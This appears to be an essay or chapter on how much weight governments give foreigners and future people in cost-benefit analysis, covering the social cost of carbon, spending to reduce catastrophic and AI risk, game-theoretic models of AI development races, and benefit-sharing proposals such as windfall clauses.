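Climate policy shows how much standing can matter. The social cost of carbon is the harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas spreads around the world and stays in the air for centuries, so the figure depends on whether officials count harm to foreigners and how they discount future harm. The table gives official American estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020, in dollars from slightly different years.

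| Estimate | Whose losses count | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration's method | Everyone's | 3% | $50 |
| First Trump administration | Those within the US | 3% | $7 |
| First Trump administration | Those within the US | 7% | $1 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Everyone's | 3% | $51 |
| EPA, 2023 | Everyone's | 2% | $190 |

The first two rows use the same discount rate and broadly the same models, so leaving out foreigners cuts the estimated harm by about six-sevenths. Raising the rate to 7% cuts what remains by about the same fraction. A rule that cost $20 million and prevented a million tonnes of emissions would easily pass a cost-benefit test at $50 a tonne but fail at $7.

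In the $190 figure, people in poor countries have standing, but their deaths still count for less than deaths in rich countries. To value deaths from heat and other causes, the EPA scaled the American value of a statistical life by each country's income and applied no equity weights.

Supporters of a domestic figure argue that Americans pay for American regulations, so officials should compare those costs with what Americans gain. CPAC, a conservative advocacy group, objects to setting global benefits against domestic costs. This position turns the trustee argument for national partiality into an accounting rule. The argument is weaker here than when a state only withholds help, because American emissions harm people abroad.

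A self-interested government may also have reason to use the global figure. In a world of ten identical countries, each tonne emitted might do $5 of harm to every country, or $50 in total, and cost $20 to prevent. A country that counted only its own losses would not pay $20 to save itself $5. But if every country prevented one tonne, each would pay $20 and avoid $50 of harm. A country therefore gains from using the global figure if doing so persuades the others to use it too.

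It is uncertain whether other countries would follow. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist accepts that Americans might pay something to make an international agreement more likely, but says its value depends on uncertain negotiations and on whether countries comply. He would keep the main analysis to effects on people within the United States. Canada has based its own global figure on American work, which shows that the United States has some influence, but a country can copy a method without cutting its emissions in return.

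In 2025 the second Trump administration moved away from both figures. It dissolved the group of agencies that produced the federal estimates and later told agencies to put a price on greenhouse gases only where a law plainly required it. An analysis that puts no price on these gases leaves out climate harm to Americans as well as to foreigners.

### How Britain does it

British officials follow the Treasury's Green Book. Its 2003 edition told them to report significant effects on people abroad separately, and generally not to go ahead with a proposal that had a net cost to the UK, even if the world as a whole would benefit. The American rule from the same year was similar.

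British practice gives later lives much more weight than American practice does. In the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, the standard discount rate is 3.5% and falls in steps to 1% for effects more than 300 years away. The rate for effects on health and life starts at 1.5%, because the Treasury leaves out the part that reflects rising incomes. At these rates, a death 100 years from now counts for about 28% of a death today, compared with 5% at the lower American rate and 0.1% at the higher one.

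Britain also avoids the argument about whose climate losses count, because since 2009 it has priced emissions at the cost of meeting its own targets, about £245 a tonne for 2021. Foreigners benefit from this price only because Britain has already committed to cutting emissions.

### What present Americans should pay to prevent a catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a government's usual cost-benefit analysis would justify spending far more on preventing extinction than the United States does, even if the analysis ignores foreigners and people who may never exist.

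In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

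The AI estimate dates from 2020, when Ord thought human-level AI had only an even chance of arriving by 2120. Someone who expects it much sooner would place more of the risk in the coming decade.

Shulman and Thornley then list measures such as vaccine research, a network to detect new diseases in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation uses deliberately cautious figures:

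1. If a catastrophe happens, each American has at least a five in nine chance of dying, since it kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people.
2. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
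5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefit exceeds the cost even when the analysis gives no weight to foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

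The next table extends their cautious calculation to other people. It supposes that foreigners earn a sixth as much as Americans on average.

| Whose deaths count | Value of lowering the risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|
| Americans already alive | $517 billion |
| All Americans | $646 billion |
| Everyone, with foreign lives valued by income | $3.5 trillion |
| Everyone, at the American value | $17.8 trillion |

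Foreigners make up more than 96% of the people saved, so giving them standing would justify programs that cost far more than $646 billion. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a measure too expensive for the United States alone could still be worthwhile if several countries shared the cost.

The weakest step is the assumed cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If only benefits to present Americans count, the measures break even when they cut the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, roughly a twenty-fourth of the risk Shulman and Thornley estimate. If the true risk for the decade is below 0.08%, no amount of spending could reduce it by that much.

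AI is the largest danger in their estimate, yet measures against it account for at most $10 billion of the cost. That spending alone would be worthwhile for present Americans if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 50,000. Someone who doubts that the full list is worth funding could therefore still support the AI measures.

A policy can also pass this test without being the best way to save lives. Spending $400 billion to save 5 million people worldwide costs $80,000 per life, while mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000. Someone who counted every living person equally would buy nets first, as long as people still needed them. The American government's test excludes this comparison because most people who need nets have no standing in it.

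### Whether longtermism asks too much of voters

Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists themselves argue for this ordinary cost-benefit policy. They say that if losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. It might pay researchers not to work on slightly dangerous technologies and build underground colonies cut off from the world, and fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would soon remove a government that did this.

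They also expect the extra spending to achieve little. Suppose the chance that an engineered disease starts to spread is 10%, and the chance that it then destroys civilisation is also 10%, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. If a government has already paid for the most effective measures, the expensive ones that remain have less risk left to remove.

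This is a good reason to start with ordinary measures, but it doesn't show that longtermists should be satisfied with them. Imran, who counts future people equally, would want to keep spending long after present Americans had stopped benefiting.

Shulman and Thornley would include future people's interests in cost-benefit analysis through what they call altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans would each give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The US Justice Department set some precedent for this when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. But on this approach, future people count only as much as present voters care about them.

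Ord objected that longtermism doesn't have to demand such sacrifices. Most people believe everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, but they don't conclude that a government may impose unlimited burdens on some people to help others. A longtermist can accept the same limits. Ord added that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without relying on vast future populations. For example, someone might feel a duty not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. He proposed only that the world raise its spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1% of its income.

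The reply was that the criticism concerned one argument, which starts from the enormous number of people who might live. Other longtermist arguments may avoid extreme demands, but unlike cost-benefit analysis, they don't give a figure for how much the risk must fall for each $1 billion a government spends. Ord is right that equal concern is compatible with limits on sacrifice, but a finance ministry would still need someone to specify those limits.

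### How much to spend on AI risk alone

Charles Jones, who earlier modelled how long to run a dangerous AI, has also estimated how much to spend on making AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's income in response, mostly through reduced economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of national income for a year (about $85,000).

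In his model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's national income would remove a quarter of the risk. The table shows the share of national income that is optimal in the model to spend each year for the decade.

| Assumption | Recommended share |
|---|---|
| Main case, with no concern for future generations | 15.8% |
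| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% |

In the last row, future people are as numerous as present ones and each of their lives is worth twice as much as an average American's remaining life, so the value at stake triples. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. With no concern for future generations, recommended spending averaged 8.1% of income and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With some concern for future generations, it was zero in only 15%.

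These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs more than 1.5 years of income. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 0.4 years of income at the value of life he uses. The model in his March 2025 draft seems to compare the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the cost of a single year.

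A smaller program that spent 1% of income for ten years would cost a tenth of a year's income. On Jones's main assumptions, it would lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. That reduction is worth about 0.04 years of income to people alive now, which is less than the cost. With his modest concern for future generations, the benefit triples to about 0.12 years and exceeds the cost. The benefit to present people alone would also exceed the cost if the risk were above about 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

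Nobody has measured how much safety such sums would buy. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. One per cent of American income is about $280 billion a year, thousands of times what Shulman and Thornley say the world spends on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The first few billion dollars could pay for the most promising research, but a government could not know whether hundreds of billions more were worth spending until it saw what that research achieved.

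## National advantage, shared risk and the race to build AI

A government that judges an AI launch by the usual cost-benefit rules gives foreigners little or no weight. This matters most when the benefits stay within the country, as with a cure reserved for citizens.

### One country's limit and the world's

Suppose a country with 4% of the world's population must choose between launching a powerful AI system now and never launching it. People everywhere have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would raise that to 60 years for the country's citizens and leave it unchanged for foreigners, while a failed launch would kill everyone at once. This example uses illustrative figures, includes only people alive now, treats every year of life as equally valuable and leaves out any other effects abroad.

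By Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison, the citizens should accept a risk of up to about 33%. After a successful launch, people worldwide would have an average of 0.04 × 60 + 0.96 × 40 = 40.8 years, so a government that counted everyone equally should accept a risk of only about 2%. If foreigners also gained 20 years, the limit would be 33% whether the government counted only its citizens or everyone.

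Even slight concern for foreigners lowers the limit sharply. It falls to 13% if a foreigner's year counts a tenth as much as a citizen's, and to under 4% if it counts half as much.

At a 2% risk, each citizen would gain almost 19 years and each foreigner would lose 0.8, so the world's total would hardly change. Foreigners would still object, because someone who expects no benefit has no self-interested reason to accept any risk.

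The example is extreme. Some benefits would cross borders even if nobody planned it, because scientists publish their results, patents expire, and a richer country buys more from its neighbours.

### Why rivals cut corners

Few governments or companies decide when to launch an AI without considering their rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

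A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number of teams is *n*, and *μ* measures how much their skill can vary. In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own:

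1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*.
4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*.

Safety therefore settles at *μ*/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The table applies the formulas with *μ* = 1, which means the largest possible gap in skill matters as much as abandoning every precaution.

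| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge raises the risk because the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it takes an 80% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, although this result seems to favour it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also lists secrecy among the harms of racing, since the public can't properly debate risks that developers hide.

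In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models speed rather than precautions. In the model, three laboratories move from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, it would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%.

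The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out their customers and everyone else. So in the model, even companies that cared only about themselves would go almost four times more slowly if they could bind one another. They race partly because each bears only a share of the danger its speed creates, but more because they are competing for commercial leadership, which accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk on average.

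These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the contest explains about 44% of the gap.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. Forcing every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller reduction than a common limit on research would achieve.

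Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Governments have more at stake and more time to think than players in a game. But the result is a warning for any country that hopes to make AI safer by staying far ahead, because its rival may take more risks to catch up.

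### The national case for speed

In the example with 40 and 60 years, no one else would launch if the government didn't. But a government may expect a rival to launch instead. Suppose the rival's launch would carry a 10% risk of extinction and, if it succeeded, would leave this country's citizens poorer and less free, with only 30 years left on average. Doing nothing then gives them 27 expected years, and the highest risk their government should accept to launch first rises from 33% to 55%.

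Someone who counts everyone equally could reach a similar conclusion. If the rival is the same size and its success would leave all foreigners with 30 years, the limit under the worldwide count rises from 2% to 31%. A cosmopolitan who thinks one country's victory would be much worse for the world than another's therefore has a reason to support a race.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made a version of this argument in November 2026, when he said that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead can also give the leading country time for safety work, if it is willing to use the time that way.

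The argument's weakness is that the rival's government can do the same calculation and would also conclude that it should accept a 55% risk to avoid losing. The calculation also assumes that launching first would stop the rival from launching, which may be true of a superintelligence but is doubtful for anything weaker.

A second example shows what happens when both countries reason this way. The risk of extinction is 5% if neither country races, 15% if one does and 30% if both do. A country that races alone always wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. The winner's citizens each get 60 years. The table gives the number of years each country's citizens can expect under two assumptions about the loser's citizens.

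| | Losers have 30 years | Losers have 55 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 43 | 55 |
| Own country races alone | 51 | 51 |
| Rival races alone | 26 | 47 |
| Both race | 32 | 40 |

If losing means 30 years, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But when both race, each gets 32 years instead of the 43 it could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the race to supporters of racing and rejects it. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller advantages than supporters think.

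The dilemma disappears if racing is dangerous enough. If the risk were 40% with one country racing and 70% with both, holding back would be best for each country whatever the other did, even if losing still meant 30 years. This is true even for a government that doesn't care about foreigners, because its own citizens would die too.

A shared interest in survival may not be enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams cut safety even though they dread a disaster. The two governments would also have to agree on how dangerous racing is. If one believes the lower figures, it will race while the other, believing the higher ones, holds back.

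### What governments say about whose benefit they seek

The Trump administration released its AI plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). According to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, winning would bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". The United States would export its AI to allies and stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. The plan also calls for research on controlling AI and spending on biosecurity, which would protect foreigners too.

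President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence", his new name for AI in general, "wins". He said the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he dismissed safety advocates' warnings by comparing them to warnings about climate change.

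In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was bringing growth to people "all around the globe", and again opposed international regulation. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Chinese president Xi Jinping's statement in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their own AI. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

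Trump holds that foreigners will benefit but should have no say. Xi appeals more directly to foreigners' interests, though China would gain influence if other countries built their economies on Chinese AI models. The sacrifices each government would make for foreigners would be better evidence of how much it values their interests than its speeches are.

The United States and China have cooperated a little on the dangers they share. In September they agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. However, Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not settled which incidents would qualify. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an analyst said one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules that make their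 own companies report such incidents.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency, reports that Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

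That same week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December. Their agreements so far could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but they don't limit how fast either side develops AI, so the main incentives to race remain.

UN officials speak for a wider group. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for international cooperation on AI and described runaway AI as an existential threat, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, which asks governments to consider people who do not yet exist but will inherit the planet. It assumes that there will be such people, so it gives little guidance on how bad it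 would be if there were none.

### Developers and "humanity"

AI companies usually describe their duties in broader terms than governments do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its stated purpose refers to the long-term benefit of humanity.

Both phrases plainly include foreigners, but they leave open how to weigh people alive now against people who may never exist. Ruth counts only the living and Imran also counts everyone who might live later, yet both could sign either statement, even if Ruth then launched at once and Imran waited for decades. "Long-term" fits Imran's view somewhat better, though people alive today also have a long-term future if they might live for centuries.

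OpenAI's charter made a more definite commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, another project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In the race model, this is a promise of low enmity towards a careful rival. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and the promise would not slow a race with a company it distrusted.

### What poorer countries stand to gain and lose

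People in poor countries could gain a lot from fast progress. An AI that designed cheap vaccines or gave reliable medical advice by telephone would help most where doctors are scarce, and faster growth does more good for people with little money.

Countries without AI projects also have less influence over the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, so most countries had none. A government without a project of its own has none to slow down, and the new US-China talks don't include other countries.

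Access is also uncertain. Effective drug combinations transformed HIV treatment in rich countries from 1996, but most Africans who needed them had to wait until prices fell in the following decade. Suppose AI-designed treatments raise remaining life expectancy to 60 years, immediately in rich countries and later in a poor one. People in the poor country have 40 years left on average, assuming Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The highest risk they should accept is 28% if the treatments arrive after ten years, 19% if they arrive after thirty, and zero if they never arrive. For these people, a firm promise of access could matter more than a launch a few years earlier.

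Open models could help, because if a hospital runs a model on its own computers, no foreign government can easily cut it off. In Gan's model, open publication would also slow the race, because no laboratory could get ahead if all of them published their findings at once. But Gan notes that real releases fall short of this and that the findings also reach foreign rivals. Criminals could use open models too, and some of their victims would live in poor countries with weak computer security.

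### Sharing the benefits

Under a proposed windfall clause, a developer would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A state could make a similar promise about treatments or technology. For the earlier example of the country with 4% of the world's population, the table shows what happens if a successful launch also gives foreigners some extra years, while the country's own citizens still gain 20 years.

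| Extra years for each foreigner | Highest risk foreigners should accept | Highest risk if everyone counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 20% | 21% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |

The citizens' limit stays at 33% throughout. Sharing therefore brings the national and worldwide limits together by making a risky launch fairer to foreigners, without making it safer.

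This works for benefits that cost little to copy, such as the formula for a drug. Money is different, because citizens lose whatever foreigners receive. Suppose the citizens' 20 extra years came from a fixed sum of money. If the country instead divided that sum equally among everyone on Earth, each person would gain 0.8 years, and the limit would be 2% for citizens and foreigners alike. A company that earned $1 trillion a year and gave away a fifth of it could pay each of 8 billion people only $25 a year, or $200 each if it paid just the poorest billion. Licences to make the treatments might be worth far more to them.

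Sharing the benefits of AI can also make a race less dangerous, if the right people receive them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a smaller gap between winning and losing leads to safer choices. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, meaning that the loser gets nothing of value. If they agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize, losing becomes worth half as much as winning, and enmity falls to 0.5. In the first table, this change lowers the risk from 50% to zero if the teams know nothing about each other's skill, and from 67% to 42% if they know everything.

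If the winner gave that third to charity instead, and the losing team did not care about the people it helped, losing would still be worth nothing to that team and the risk would not change. A clause that helps the world's poor may be fair, but it can slow the race only if it also makes losing less bad for the rivals.

The same is true of the two rival countries. With the lower set of risks, holding back becomes each country's best choice, whatever the other does, once the loser's citizens can expect about 7.4 of the 20 extra years that the winner's citizens would get. This holds even if neither country cares about the other's people, as long as each believes that the other would share.

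That belief is hard to justify when the winner might have overwhelming power and no longer need anyone's goodwill. A court might enforce a company's promise, but nobody could easily enforce one made by the government that controlled the first superintelligence. Foreign governments would be safer asking for something before the launch, such as working copies of medical models, the right to manufacture new drugs, or a vote in the body that decides whether to go ahead.
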